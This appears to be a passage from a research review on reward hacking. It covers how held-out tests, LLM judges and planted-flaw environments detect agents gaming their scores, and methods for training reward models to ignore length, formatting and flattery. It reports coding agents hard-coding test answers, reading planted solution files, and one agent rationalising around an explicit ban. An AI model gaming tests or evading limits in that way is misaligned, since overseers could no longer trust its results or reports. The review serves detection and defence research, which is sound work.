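A simpler perturbation is to run an agent's program on tests the agent has not seen. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026), in *EvilGenie*, compared this method with asking a language model to read the program. They gave coding agents 154 difficult programming problems and let them read and edit the files containing the tests and the script that runs them. They withheld 30 percent of each problem's tests, up to ten.

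On the 145 problems with a clear specification, three commercial agents produced nine solutions that passed the visible tests and failed a held-out one. Two solutions hard-coded the answers. Three used a heuristic, such as solving small cases properly and returning a fixed value for large ones. The other four were genuine attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case. Three more heuristic solutions, from Claude Code, passed all the tests, including the held-out ones.

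The GPT-5 judge, which saw only the problem and the finished code, did better. It raised one false alarm on the clear problems and missed no known exploit. Gabor and colleagues found that adding the held-out tests to the judge helped very little. However, they had only 12 confirmed exploits, and people reviewed mainly the solutions that at least one detector had flagged, so the count probably leaves out any exploit that every detector missed.

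The weakness may be in these particular tests. Gabor and colleagues drew the held-out tests at random from the same collection as the visible ones, so the two sets tend to have the same gaps. If a problem's tests include no large inputs with a nonzero answer, a program that returns zero for every large input will pass both sets. Zhao and colleagues' hidden tests combine features, so they at least cover something new. In their study, the gap between visible and hidden results grew by 28 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code size, although ordinary bugs could explain some of that growth.

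Judges can also do badly. *BenchShield* (2026) gave a language model the task, a record of the agent's actions and the result, but no evidence from the grading system. The model classified only 36.4 percent of runs correctly, worse than a coin toss. By majority vote over three trials, it missed 65 percent of the exploits and flagged 62.5 percent of the legitimate runs. The record shows what the agent tried, but may not show whether the attempt affected the score. Gabor and colleagues had an easier case, because a hard-coded answer is visible in a short program.

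The quality of the judge probably matters too. According to the subtitle of *Hacking or Just Failing?* (2026), a more capable monitor is better at separating exploits from honest failures. A judge can also supplement a perturbation test by reading the code of a program that failed a held-out test and looking for the reason.

### What each test keeps the same

The table compares the four perturbation tests. The last column gives an example of an exploit that each could miss.

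| Test | Held fixed | Changed | Could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isomorphic Perturbation Testing | The model's answer | Names of trains and cars | A list that identifies trains by their attributes |
| EnvLunch's altered copies | The agent's query | Rows and, in Python tasks, numbers | A list of order numbers |
| Evaluator Stress Test | The judge | The answer's formatting or wording | A confident false claim |
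| EvilGenie's held-out tests | The agent's program | Test cases from the same collection | A heuristic that suits the whole collection |

The Evaluator Stress Test keeps the grader and changes the output, while the other three tests keep the output and change what it has to handle. Renaming a train puzzle clearly leaves the puzzle the same, but the Evaluator Stress Test needs elaborate audits because a rewritten essay may well be a different essay.

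Akter and colleagues tried the stress test on exploits that still work when the formatting changes: false claims, flattering agreement and invented citations. It caught 12 to 18 percent of them, compared with 76 percent of exploits that depended on formatting. The detector that compares the judge with human ratings caught 67 to 71 percent, but it can be used only when those ratings are available.

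Some of the gaps are cheap to close once somebody has thought of the exploit. Gabor and colleagues could generate large inputs, for example.

### Planting the flaw

Researchers can measure how many exploits a detector misses by testing it in environments with planted flaws, where the exploits are known. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, built such environments from text versions of games such as Wordle, Sudoku and Battleship. They gave the agent a small file system with the solution hidden in a file, or added a bug to the rules and let the agent read the faulty code. For example, the altered Wordle accepts a word that is too short and fills in the missing letters correctly. Software records whether the agent opens the file or triggers the bug, so no judge is needed.

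The rate at which models used a flaw, averaged over four types of flaw, ranged from 8.5 percent for GPT-5.4 to 28.5 percent for Grok 4.1 Fast. In a separate experiment with five models, the rate generally rose as the games got harder, for example when Wordle allowed fewer guesses. Helff and colleagues found the same pattern in the train puzzles, so a tester who uses only easy tasks is likely to see few exploits.

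These records are good ground truth for whether an agent used a flaw, but not for whether its score depended on the flaw. An agent may open a file and then solve the puzzle without using its contents, and Roth and colleagues acknowledge that a weak model may trigger a bug by accident. A perturbation test could help. Because the designers added the flaw, the original game is a perfect patched environment, and a tester could replay the agent's moves in it. A Wordle win that relied on a short word would fail in the replay, but one that relied on the hidden solution would survive because the word would still be correct. To catch that exploit, the tester would have to change the secret word and let the agent play again without the file.

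*BAITBENCH* (2026) also plants optional shortcuts, in machine-learning tasks, but uses two language models to label exploits. The models receive the agent's code and its recomputed scores on both public and held-out data, so their evidence includes the result of a perturbation test. By their labels, the average exploit rate ranged from 21 percent for a Kimi model to 76 percent for Claude Opus. These judges can recognize exploits that nobody planted, but the reliability of the labels depends on the judges.

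Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, moved the planted flaws to 89 realistic programming tasks. They added an "admin" folder holding the reference solution and the tests, with a note describing its contents. With no further instruction, five newer agents opened the planted files in 23 to 48 percent of runs. A general instruction to avoid unintended solutions lowered the rate to between 12 and 25 percent for four of them, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate rose from 48 to 60 percent. An explicit ban on reading the folder reduced the rate to zero for three agents. GLM-5.2 sometimes ignored the intent of the ban, and in one run it reasoned that running the files was different from reading them.

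Roth and colleagues describe their method as "sound but not complete." Every access it records happened, but it counts an agent that exploits some other weakness as honest, so the true rate of exploitation may be higher. In grading detectors, a correct flag on an exploit of an unplanted weakness would count as a false alarm unless somebody checked the run by hand.

They also tested four of the agents on two other benchmarks. On EvilGenie, the agents cheated in at most 2 percent of runs. On ImpossibleBench, where the tests contradict the specification and a program can pass only by treating the tests as special cases, they cheated in 78 to 100 percent. GLM-5.2 opened the planted files most often of the four, but cheated least often on ImpossibleBench. A detector's results on leaked solutions are therefore a poor guide to how it would do on hard-coded tests.

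## Can a reward model be trained to ignore what exploits use?

A detector looks for an exploit after an agent has found one. When the grader is a trained model, a developer can intervene earlier by training the grader to give no credit for the features that exploits depend on.

Reward models suit this idea better than most graders. Their training data already includes the label, which is the answer a person preferred out of two. The likely spurious features, such as length, formatting and flattery, are easy to recognize and fairly easy to edit. A developer can also train a language model on the resulting scores and see what it learns to exploit.

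### How a preference becomes a policy

A reward model gives each answer a number r. Developers usually assume that people prefer answer A to answer B with probability

σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

and training looks for rewards that make the recorded preferences as probable as possible. If people chose the longer of two otherwise equal answers 70 percent of the time, the best-fitting reward for the longer one would be about 0.85 higher.

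The developers then train a language model, the policy, to earn high rewards, with a penalty of weight β for straying from the model it started as. When β is large, so that optimization is mild, the effect on any feature of the answers is roughly

change in the feature's average ≈ (covariance of the feature and the reward) / β

The covariance here is calculated across the starting model's own answers to a given prompt. The policy therefore learns whatever accompanies a high reward, even if it is unrelated to quality. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes a formal analysis that traces the growth of flattery during training to this kind of covariance.

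Such features still affect the scores that good reward models give. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, four of them among the best available. When a correct answer began with an expression of doubt, the models' accuracy in choosing it over a wrong answer fell by 22.6 percent on average. When a user suggested a wrong answer to a question that a model could otherwise get right, the model preferred that answer 24 to 63 percent of the time.

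### Making the reward independent of an attribute

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, aim for a property called *counterfactual invariance*:

r(T(z)) = r(T(z′)) for all z and z′

Here T is a prompt with its answer, and z is the value of an irrelevant attribute. If the attribute is length, a 100-word answer should get the same reward as the 50-word answer that would have existed if length alone had been different.

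Nobody has that 50-word answer, and it is hard to write one. Wang and colleagues therefore enforce a weaker condition, that the reward be statistically independent of length across the dataset. They sort the answers into bins by length and add a penalty called *maximum mean discrepancy*, which grows with the difference between the bins' distributions of reward:

loss = preference loss + λ · Σ MMD(rewards in bin m, rewards in bin m′)

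A reward can be statistically independent of length without being counterfactually invariant to it. Suppose half the prompts are about cooking and half about math, and a reward model gives +1 to long cooking answers and short math answers, and −1 to all others. If long and short answers are equally common in both subjects, half of the long answers and half of the short ones get +1. The penalty is then zero, although switching any answer between long and short would flip its reward.

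The penalty can also apply to a correct reward model. If careful writers tend to write longer answers, long answers deserve a higher average reward. The conditional version of the method should reduce this problem, because it compares the bins separately for preferred and rejected answers.

In their clearest test, Wang and colleagues used prompts that gave a question and the user's tentative answer. They added "Yes, you are right" to the start of the preferred response in 80 percent of the training pairs and to the start of the rejected response in the other 20 percent. They then trained Llama-3 8B, an open language model, against each reward model and drew 50 responses to every test prompt. With an ordinary reward model, all 50 responses contained the phrase for 92.7 percent of prompts. The unconditional penalty reduced this to 62.6 percent and the conditional one to 19.8 percent. But the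 user's tentative answer was always correct, so the phrase was true. The test therefore shows that the penalty can suppress a cue that somebody has labeled, but not that it can suppress flattery while preserving deserved agreement.

Whether the conditional or unconditional version of the penalty works better depends on the data. On a set of restaurant reviews where every positive training example mentioned food, the conditional penalty raised the policy's accuracy from between 59 and 79 percent to at least 97 percent. On film reviews, it lowered accuracy by up to 21 points, while the unconditional penalty raised it from about 74 to 88 percent. The length experiments used Alpaca, a public set of instructions and answers. Policies trained with either version did better against the starting model than policies trained with an ordinary reward model and a simple length penalty.

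### Editing one quality at a time

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2026) specifies which attributes should affect the reward instead of which should not. Its method, CROME, uses a large language model to identify the attributes of a good answer to each question, such as accuracy or conciseness. The same model then rewrites answers to improve or damage one attribute at a time, and the reward model learns to prefer the better version.

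To teach the reward model what to ignore, CROME also attaches two existing answers to an unrelated question and labels the pair a tie. Neither answer is useful for that question, so any difference in their rewards must come from irrelevant features, which nobody has to identify.

Srivastava and colleagues trained on UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. They compared CROME with an ordinary reward model and with RRM, an earlier method that also uses answers from other questions. RewardBench is a standard set of answer pairs, and reWordBench changes pairs like these in ways that should not affect the ranking, for example by paraphrasing. For the last two rows, they trained a policy with each reward model, and a language model judged the policy's answers. All figures are percentages.

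| Measure | Ordinary | RRM | CROME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on RewardBench | 81.2 | 82.5 | 87.8 |
| Accuracy on reWordBench | 60.0 | 64.7 | 73.1 |
| Accuracy when the correct answer is at least 100 tokens shorter | 63.5 | 67.7 | 83.2 |
| Policy's win rate, adjusted for length | 52.4 | 56.2 | 59.9 |
| Policy's win rate, unadjusted | 77.7 | 79.6 | 78.5 |

CROME's policy is the best after the adjustment for length and slightly behind RRM's without it. In another test, each reward model picked the answer it rated highest out of 32. A GPT-4 judge preferred CROME's choice in 45 percent of cases and the ordinary model's in 22 percent.

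These gains are large. CROME also scored 2.9 percent higher on RewardBench than the model that wrote its rewrites, so it did not simply copy that model. But CROME did about 31 percent worse than RRM on one of reWordBench's 23 changes, apparently the addition of irrelevant code. A reward model may also learn less from the ties than intended. It could satisfy them by rewarding length or good formatting only in answers that address the question.

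### Similar answers and wider margins

Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, try to handle several shortcuts at once. Their method, PRISM, treats changes such as lengthening an answer or altering its tone as a *group* of transformations, which means that any two can be combined and any one can be undone. A *kernel* κ measures how similar two answers are. Averaging it over all transformed versions of both answers gives a kernel that ignores the transformations:

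K(A, B) = average of κ(gA, hB) over all transformations g and h

Lengthening A does not change K, because the average already includes every longer and shorter version of A.

Nobody can compute this average for real text, so PRISM uses a substitute. It measures each shortcut directly and calculates a similarity s, which is close to 1 if the two answers match on the shortcuts and close to 0 if they differ greatly. The loss for a pair is

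−log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected) − λ₁s)

and a second term penalizes any correlation between the reward and a shortcut. The effect of s is to demand a wider margin when the shortcuts cannot explain the preference. That is sensible, but s changes when somebody lengthens one of the answers and K does not, so the theory of invariant kernels gives the practical method little support.

Ye and colleagues trained PRISM on a mixture of eight public preference datasets. It scored 87.8 percent on RewardBench, compared with 87.0 for the best rival and 84.7 for an ordinary reward model with the same base. They also report that using PRISM led to policies with higher win rates than using an ordinary reward model, RRM or a method that corrects only for length.

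The results on RM-Bench, a benchmark that separates style from substance, are less encouraging. PRISM had the highest overall accuracy of the models compared, at 71.0 percent. It was right on 90.6 percent of the easy pairs but only 46.9 percent of the hard ones, in which style favors the worse answer. Random guessing would get 50 percent. Yet PRISM's rewards there had almost no correlation with length, tone or flattery. Evidently, style can still mislead a reward model whose rewards barely correlate with any of the listed shortcuts.

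### Splitting what the model knows about an answer

*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes CausalRM, a method that does not need a list of features to ignore. CausalRM divides the language model's internal summary of an answer into two parts and computes the reward from the first part only. An auxiliary predictor is trained to predict the preference from the second part, and training adjusts the split to make it fail. Another component must reconstruct the original summary from both parts, which stops the method from discarding information. A penalty limits how much information the first part contains.

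It is not clear why this method would remove spurious features. It separates features that predict preference from features that do not, and a spurious feature does predict preference in the training data. If people preferred longer answers in that data, for example, then length helps to predict their preferences, and the objective should put it in the part that determines the reward. Lin and colleagues proved the related point that pooled data alone are not enough to identify which of two predictive features is the stable one.

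CausalRM nevertheless did well on a planted cue. Yang and colleagues added "Sure, here is the response:" to 80 percent of the preferred answers and 20 percent of the rejected ones in a public dataset of conversations. In the test, the phrase was equally common in preferred and rejected answers. Compared with training on clean data, an ordinary reward model lost 11.4 points of accuracy and CausalRM lost 1.7. The limit on information probably accounts for much of the difference, because InfoRM, an earlier method with a similar limit but no split, lost only 4.0.

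On the clean conversations, CausalRM raised accuracy from 70.6 to 72.3 percent, and on four other dialogue datasets from 59.7 to 62.3 percent. A language model judge rated its policy better than the ordinary one in 54.8 percent of comparisons and worse in 12.1 percent. The math results are better evidence because they depend on correct final answers rather than a judge's ratings. On five unfamiliar sets of problems, the policy trained with CausalRM got 89.6 percent right, compared with 83.1 percent for the policy trained with the ordinary reward model. InfoRM's policy got 49.9 percent, down from 80.0 percent for the model it started from, so resistance to a planted phrase does not guarantee a good policy.

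Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) prove in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* that, under certain assumptions about how the data arose, a method can recover the non-spurious factors without measuring the spurious ones. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) object in *Reward Bias Substitution* that preference data cannot confirm the causal structure the proof assumes.

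### Who decides what is irrelevant?

The first method and PRISM need someone to list the irrelevant attributes, and CROME relies on a language model to name the relevant ones. These lists can easily be wrong. For example, PRISM's shortcuts include GPT-4o's ratings of an answer's creativity and helpfulness, so its second term penalizes a reward model for scoring answers in line with GPT-4o's helpfulness ratings. The penalty weights never exceed 0.1, which probably limits the damage.

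Software can find candidate spurious features that nobody thought of. *UNMASK* (2026) describes an automatic search that found length, formatting and refusal wording in a preference benchmark without instructions to look for them. Among the safety questions, the odds of being the preferred answer were 161 times as high for answers with an apologetic refusal. Refusing is often the right response to a dangerous request, so a person still has to decide whether refusal wording should predict preference.

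*RewardExplainer* (2026) generates explanations of a reward model's choices and keeps those that cite features that seem unrelated to quality. It then adds these features to rejected answers and trains the reward model to keep rejecting them. Selecting the features still requires the same judgment about what is unrelated to quality.

The judgment is difficult for length because some questions need long answers, so part of the correlation between length and preference reflects useful content. Lamparth and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers balanced a dataset so that length no longer predicted preference. The reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5 to 52.6 percent, barely above chance. Correcting for length can also go too far. Fein and colleagues compared short correct answers to math problems with padded versions of the same answers. The oldest of their five reward models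 favored padding, while several newer ones, whose developers had tried to remove that bias, penalized it enough to choose some wrong answers over right ones.

Fein and colleagues corrected much of a reward model's preference for padded answers. They found the direction in the model's internal activity that separates padded answers from concise ones, and subtracted it. The same technique did not work for flattery. Reducing agreement with users who were wrong also reduced agreement with users who were right, or caused other problems. Agreement is irrelevant only when the user is mistaken, and a reward model cannot apply that rule unless it can identify the correct answer.

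### The preference is a proxy too

All these methods assume the recorded preference is correct except for the influence of the chosen attributes. If people like being flattered, flattery causes the label, much as a table of test answers causes a passing score.

How much people reward flattery is uncertain. *Rater State Bias* cites earlier evidence that people tend to prefer answers that match their own views. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) finds a more limited effect in three preference datasets. Preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate. Even if the average effect is limited, a policy can still exploit the cases in which raters rewarded agreement with a false claim.

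*Rater State Bias* points out that people who work under the same conditions may share a bias, which checking whether they agree would miss. If the raters all favored flattery, an invariance method that treated each rater as an environment would keep flattery as a stable feature.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proposes constraining the policy instead. Training can change the policy in other ways, but it is not allowed to make the policy agree with the user's stance more often. This constraint doesn't require correct labels, but a designer has to decide that more agreement is never an improvement.

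### What the policy exploits next

Removing one spurious feature can make a policy rely more on another, and a small calculation with made-up numbers shows how. Suppose that

reward = quality + length + 0.5 · confidence

where each feature has variance 1 and quality is unrelated to the other two. Hedging takes words, so let length and confidence have a correlation of −0.5. The covariance of confidence with the reward is then −0.5 + 0.5 = 0, and by the earlier formula mild training leaves confidence alone. If a developer deletes length from the reward, the covariance becomes 0.5, and training makes the answers more confident. The credit for confidence in the reward model has not changed.

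Lamparth and colleagues observed this pattern in a real policy. They trained a small Llama model on UltraFeedback prompts using a strong reward model, and in some runs they subtracted up to 8 points of reward for every 100 tokens. They ran each setting four times.

| Measure | No length penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
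| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

Without the penalty, confidence and trivia accuracy stayed where they had been before training, so the penalty caused the change. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test did not change, and flattery did not change by a statistically significant amount. The rise in confidence was small compared with the loss of trivia accuracy, some of which may be direct damage from a heavy penalty. Either way, a developer who checked only length would have judged the correction successful.

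Lamparth and colleagues prove that no statistic computed on a fixed set of test answers can show whether a correction to the reward model worked, even when the true quality of every answer is known. They construct four cases that have identical test results and differ only in the policy's starting model. In one case the correction helps, and in another it makes the policy worse by shifting it to a different spurious feature.

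They also retested a published correction for length, which reduced the average size of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037 across many prompts. But among answers to the same prompt, four of the five reward models now tended to score shorter answers higher, and for three of them the correlation was stronger than before the correction. This is the cooking and math problem in real data. It matters because a policy only chooses between answers to the prompt it is given. The distribution-matching penalty and PRISM's correlation penalty also pool different prompts, so they may have the same weakness.

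Lamparth and colleagues recommend comparing answers from policies trained with and without a correction, and recording the answers' quality, length, confidence and flattery. This comparison can show that the policy did not switch to another feature on the list, but it cannot rule out a switch to an unlisted one. They surveyed 30 published methods and found none with enough reported results to pass even this limited test. The published measurements of CROME's policies cover answer length and how often the policies refuse harmless requests, but not how confident the answers sound.

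## When does stability give the wrong verdict?

Rerunning a strategy in a patched environment can mislead a tester in two ways. An exploit may keep its score because the patch left in place the flaw it relies on, and testers usually take a stable score as a sign of honest work. A sound strategy's score may collapse because the patch removed something the strategy was allowed to use, and testers usually take a collapse as a sign of an exploit.

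The train puzzles of Helff and colleagues can illustrate all four outcomes. In each puzzle, an agent must find a rule that explains why some trains go east and others west. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that several agents each attempt 100 puzzles and the checker accepts 90 answers from each. A tester then checks the same answers against altered copies of the puzzles.

| Agent's strategy | Change to the puzzles | Accepted before | Accepted after | Verdict from stability |
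|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds a real rule | New names for trains and cars | 90 | 90 | Sound (right) |
| Lists the eastbound trains by name | New names for trains and cars | 90 | 0 | Exploit (right) |
| Lists the eastbound trains by their attributes | New names for trains and cars | 90 | 90 | Sound (wrong) |
| Finds a real rule | Red and blue cars swap colors | 90 | 35 | Exploit (wrong) |

The agent that finds real rules appears twice because its verdict depends on what the tester changes. A rule about red cars still works after the renaming, but it fails when the tester repaints the cars and leaves the labels alone. After the repainting, only rules about other attributes, such as length, still work. The list of attributes passes because renaming doesn't change the attributes.

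### A flaw that every variant shares

If all of a tester's environments share a flaw, exploiting it correlates with a high score in all of them, so a method that keeps stable features will keep the exploit. In the terms of invariance theory, the exploit relies on a stable but unwanted feature.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* documents a case of this. A rubric is a list of criteria for a good answer, and a verifier, usually a language model, decides which of them an answer meets. In the study, models trained on medical and science questions with a weak verifier made large gains that stronger verifiers did not confirm, often because the weak one gave credit to answers that met only part of a compound criterion. Changing the verifier exposes this kind of exploit.

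But strong verifiers that used the rubric also favored some answers that judges without the rubric rated worse overall. Swapping one verifier for another can't reveal a fault in the rubric, because every verifier applies it. When the judges without the rubric disagree with the verifiers, that is good evidence of a shared flaw but not proof, because those judges can be wrong too.

Graders with different rubrics can also share a weakness. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), a model trained against a language-model judge ended up producing only openers such as "Solution", with no reasoning. Many other strong judges also reward such openers, so replacing the judge would often have left the exploit intact.

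A stable score can also mislead because an agent may behave differently when it recognizes a test.

### A useful regularity that the patch removed

The opposite mistake is to reject a useful feature because it is unstable. Rosenfeld and colleagues distinguish the best predictor that uses only invariant features from the *Bayes classifier*, which makes the best possible use of everything informative in one environment. In the earlier example of cows and camels, a classifier that used only the animal's shape was right 84 percent of the time. One that combined shape with greenness and brightness would be right 99 percent of the time in the first country, but only 5 percent in the country where the background cues reverse. If people will only ever use the classifier in the first country, ignoring the background lowers its accuracy by 15 points and has no benefit.

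Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, show that ordinary good practice can produce this kind of reliance. They study linear regression with a penalty on large weights, which analysts often add because it makes predictions less sensitive to noise. Each input has a core feature, such as a boat, and a spurious one, such as a blue background, and the label depends only on the core feature. To measure reliance on the background, they replace the boat with an unrelated foreground, such as a truck, and calculate

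C = covariance of the model's new output with the original label

Since the new foreground is unrelated to the label, any covariance must come from the background.

Without the penalty, C is zero on average. But Bombari and Mondelli prove that the penalty giving the lowest error on ordinary test data falls in a range where C is positive and still rising.

A small example shows how a penalty on the weights creates this reliance. Suppose the label equals the core feature, the core and background features each have variance 1, and their correlation is 0.8. With unlimited data and no penalty, regression gives the core feature a weight of 1 and the background a weight of 0. With a penalty of 0.5 times the sum of the squared weights, the weights become 0.53 and 0.25, because splitting the weight between two correlated inputs gives a smaller penalty than putting it all on one. C is then 0.25 × 0.8,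 or 0.2. The penalty has no benefit here because the data are unlimited and have no noise. With limited, noisy data, it can reduce the error from noise by more than the misplaced weight adds.

The model does worse when foregrounds and backgrounds no longer go together. If the outputs and labels have mean 0 and variance 1, the average squared error is then at least 2 − 2√(1 − C²), or about 0.27 when C is 0.5. A tester who puts trucks on blue backgrounds would therefore see the model get worse, even though its developer had correctly chosen the setting that worked best on ordinary pictures.

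Agents can face the same problem. Suppose a coding agent finds bugs by reading a project's error messages, and a patch deletes the messages. The agent's score would fall, even though good programmers read error messages too.

### What a robust agent must have learned

A tester might hope to avoid both mistakes by requiring success under a very wide range of changes. Richens and Everitt (2024) seem to support this in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, where they prove that an agent that does well under enough changes must have learned how its environment works.

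They measure performance by *regret*, the expected score an agent loses compared with the best possible policy. They consider *local interventions*, which alter one variable in a way that doesn't depend on the others, for example by fixing its value or adding a constant to it. A tester can also mix interventions, applying each with some probability. The agent knows which change has occurred but can't retrain afterwards.

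Suppose an agent has an optimal policy for every such mixture. Richens and Everitt prove that, in almost all decision tasks of the type they study, an observer could work out from its choices alone

- which variables cause which, among all those that influence the score, and
- the joint probability distribution of those variables.

If the agent's regret is small but not zero, the observer can recover an approximate model. The errors in the model's probabilities grow in proportion to the regret, and the model may omit weak causal links. The result holds only if the best policy depends on the environment, since an agent that should always do the same thing needs no model.

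A made-up example shows how choices can reveal probabilities. An agent decides whether to give antibiotics to everyone in a hospital ward. It gains 1 point for each infected patient it treats, loses 1 for each healthy patient it treats, and gets nothing if it treats nobody. Normally 20 percent of the patients are infected. Now suppose an accident infects a random fraction q of the ward. The infection rate becomes

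0.2 + 0.8q

and the agent should treat the ward once this exceeds one half, which happens at q = 0.375. An observer who sees the agent switch at that point can work backwards to the normal rate of 20 percent. If the agent may lose up to 0.1 points per patient, it could switch anywhere between about 0.31 and 0.44, and the observer could only conclude that the normal rate is between 11 and 27 percent.

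The proof uses many such switching points, with interventions on different variables, to recover the whole causal model. Richens and Everitt also tested the procedure on 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with two hidden variables.

A classifier that relies on a shortcut, such as identifying cows by the grass, can't have low regret if the changes break that shortcut, for example by putting cows on beaches. But low regret does not show that the agent is doing what its designer intended, because regret is measured against the objective the agent has, even if that objective is flawed.

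Suppose the hospital scores the agent by laboratory reports instead of actual infections. Normally the two agree. Then someone contaminates half of the samples, so that these test positive whether or not the patient is infected. Sixty percent of the reports are now positive, and treating everyone earns an average of 0.2 points per patient. The agent does this and has zero regret. Yet only 20 percent of the patients are infected, so by the original measure treating everyone loses an average of 0.6 points per patient. The agent may know that contamination caused the extra positive results, but acting on that knowledge would not improve its score.

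Two details of the theorem further limit its use against exploits. It covers only variables that influence the score, so the agent's model could omit allergies to the antibiotic if these don't affect the laboratory report. The theorem also excludes changes to the objective itself, such as replacing the laboratory report with a better measure of infection, which is the change a tester would most want to make.

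Richens and Everitt also prove a converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to find good policies for any objective defined on the model's variables. So an agent that understands its environment well is presumably also better at exploiting a flawed score.

The theorem covers only tasks, such as classification, in which the agent's decision does not affect the environment. Richens and Everitt expected that they could remove this limit. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) cites a follow-up that, judging by its title, shows the result holds "even under mediation," that is, when the agent's actions may affect the score through the environment. This extension would cover robots and game-playing agents, but it wouldn't fix a flawed objective.

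### What researchers mean by "spurious"

Even an agent with a perfect causal model can exploit a flaw, which raises the question of what makes a feature spurious. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2026) examines how researchers use the word "spurious". Bell and Wang searched for papers on spurious correlations and shortcuts, and classified 287 of them by the objections they contain. A paper can count in more than one row.

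| Objection to the correlation | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| It does not hold in other data | 126 | 44% |
| It is irrelevant to the task | 104 | 36% |
| It is harmful | 80 | 28% |
| A person would not use it | 53 | 18% |
| It is not causal | 12 | 4% |

The statistical definition is therefore the least common. The exact shares depend on how Bell and Wang read papers that are often vague, but the gap between 4 percent and the other shares is too large for this to matter much.

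Sometimes the objections all apply to the same feature. Bell and Wang describe a model that was supposed to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays but relied on a metal token that technicians place at the edge of the image. The token is irrelevant to the lungs, its position differs between hospitals, no doctor would use it for a diagnosis, and a wrong diagnosis could hurt someone.

In other cases the criteria conflict. Bell and Wang point out that bright nights and large tides go together because the phase of the moon affects both. A statistician would call the relation spurious, since brightening the night would not move the sea, but it is stable and could help predict the tides. A program that draws almost every nurse as a woman also relies on a fairly stable fact, since most nurses are women, but many people would object to the result. Requiring models to reason as people do would count against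 AlphaGo's Move 37, which experts found bizarre. It might also allow the list of eastbound trains, since a bored student could easily hand in the same list.

Rosenfeld and colleagues object to one of these uses. They write that researchers have come to call any feature spurious if it correlates with the label but doesn't cause it. This includes features that the label causes, and a correlation between a cause and its effect isn't spurious in the statistical sense. In the wheat example, the price is an unreliable guide to the harvest because the market rules can change, not because the relation is a coincidence. Rosenfeld and colleagues therefore use "environmental" instead of "spurious".

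The invariant features in their model could be either causes or effects of the label, and the data would look the same. At least in this model, then, whether a feature is stable is a separate question from whether it is causal.

The objection is right. Passing a test is an effect of writing a correct program, so a rule against all non-causal features would forbid the use of test scores. A table of test answers, by contrast, does cause a passing score. Calling an exploit "spurious" is reasonable if the word means "unstable", but only if the speaker also specifies under which changes the relation is unstable.

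### Unstable under which changes?

There is a good case that instability is an objective mark of an exploit. Once a tester has chosen a change, whether the score falls is a matter of fact. Anyone who renames the trains will find that the list of names fails. The result can also correct a tester's first impression, as it did when GPT-5 disguised a list of cars as a rule. In that respect, a perturbation test is much better than asking people whether an answer looks honest.

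The difficulty is choosing which change in the data to test. Bell and Wang found that researchers who want correlations to hold in other data rarely specify which data. Requiring a correlation to hold in all possible data would make every correlation spurious, because each one fails in some of those data.

Even the correct day-counting program would fail such a requirement. Britain skipped eleven days when it changed calendars in September 1752, so only 18 days passed between the 1st and the 30th of that month. A program that uses modern calendar arithmetic gives 29, so its score would fall if a tester included such dates. That would be an absurd reason to reject the program for a payroll system, but a good one for a database of old parish records.

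The train puzzles depend on a similar choice. Helff and colleagues rename the trains and keep their attributes fixed because the task is to find a pattern in those attributes. Logic alone doesn't require this, since a tester could swap the words "red" and "blue" just as systematically. If the task had been to memorize which trains go east, a fair test would have repainted the cars and kept the names. That test would have passed a memorized list and rejected the rule about red cars as a shortcut. This is why Geirhos and colleagues require a well-defined intended solution before anyone tests for shortcuts. Invariance methods also depend on this choice, since someone has to divide the data into environments.

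Whether an answer fails when the trains get new names is therefore an objective fact, just as it is a fact that one town lies north of another. Calling the answer an exploit adds the claim that the names should not have mattered, and the evidence for that claim comes from the purpose of the task. So the test result counts against a strategy only in light of that purpose.

That makes the verdict relative, but not arbitrary. The instructions for the train puzzles state what kind of rule the solver should find, and nobody seriously thinks train names are part of it. An arbitrary verdict is more likely in open-ended tasks, where a tester who dislikes a strategy can nearly always find some change that breaks it. Testers can reduce this risk by specifying the acceptable changes before they see the results. Bell and Wang mention a proposal that parties with different interests, including developers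 and users, should define such tests.

### Does a later patch show what was intended?

Laws and contracts might let us learn the intention behind a rule without relying on the tester. People find loopholes in them, and the institutions responsible sometimes close those loopholes years later. Perhaps the change shows what the rule was for.

*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) provides material for testing this idea with SocioHack, a benchmark of 72 simulated systems of rules. Thirty-two are based on real rules with loopholes that later amendments closed. Liu and colleagues removed those amendments and trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open language model, to write plans that score well under the earlier rules. They never told it to look for loopholes. A second language model simulated the results of each plan. Whenever a plan succeeded through a loophole,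 they banned that loophole, so the model had to find something else.

For 61.25 percent of the removed amendments, at least one of the trained model's plans used the loophole that the amendment had closed. Of all its plans, 90.85 percent matched some amendment in this way. A language model judged the matches and agreed with human reviewers on 93 of 100 pairs.

Most of this was already present before training. When Liu and colleagues drew the same number of plans from the original model, the plans matched 53.75 percent of the amendments. The loopholes are publicly documented, so the model had probably read about many of them.

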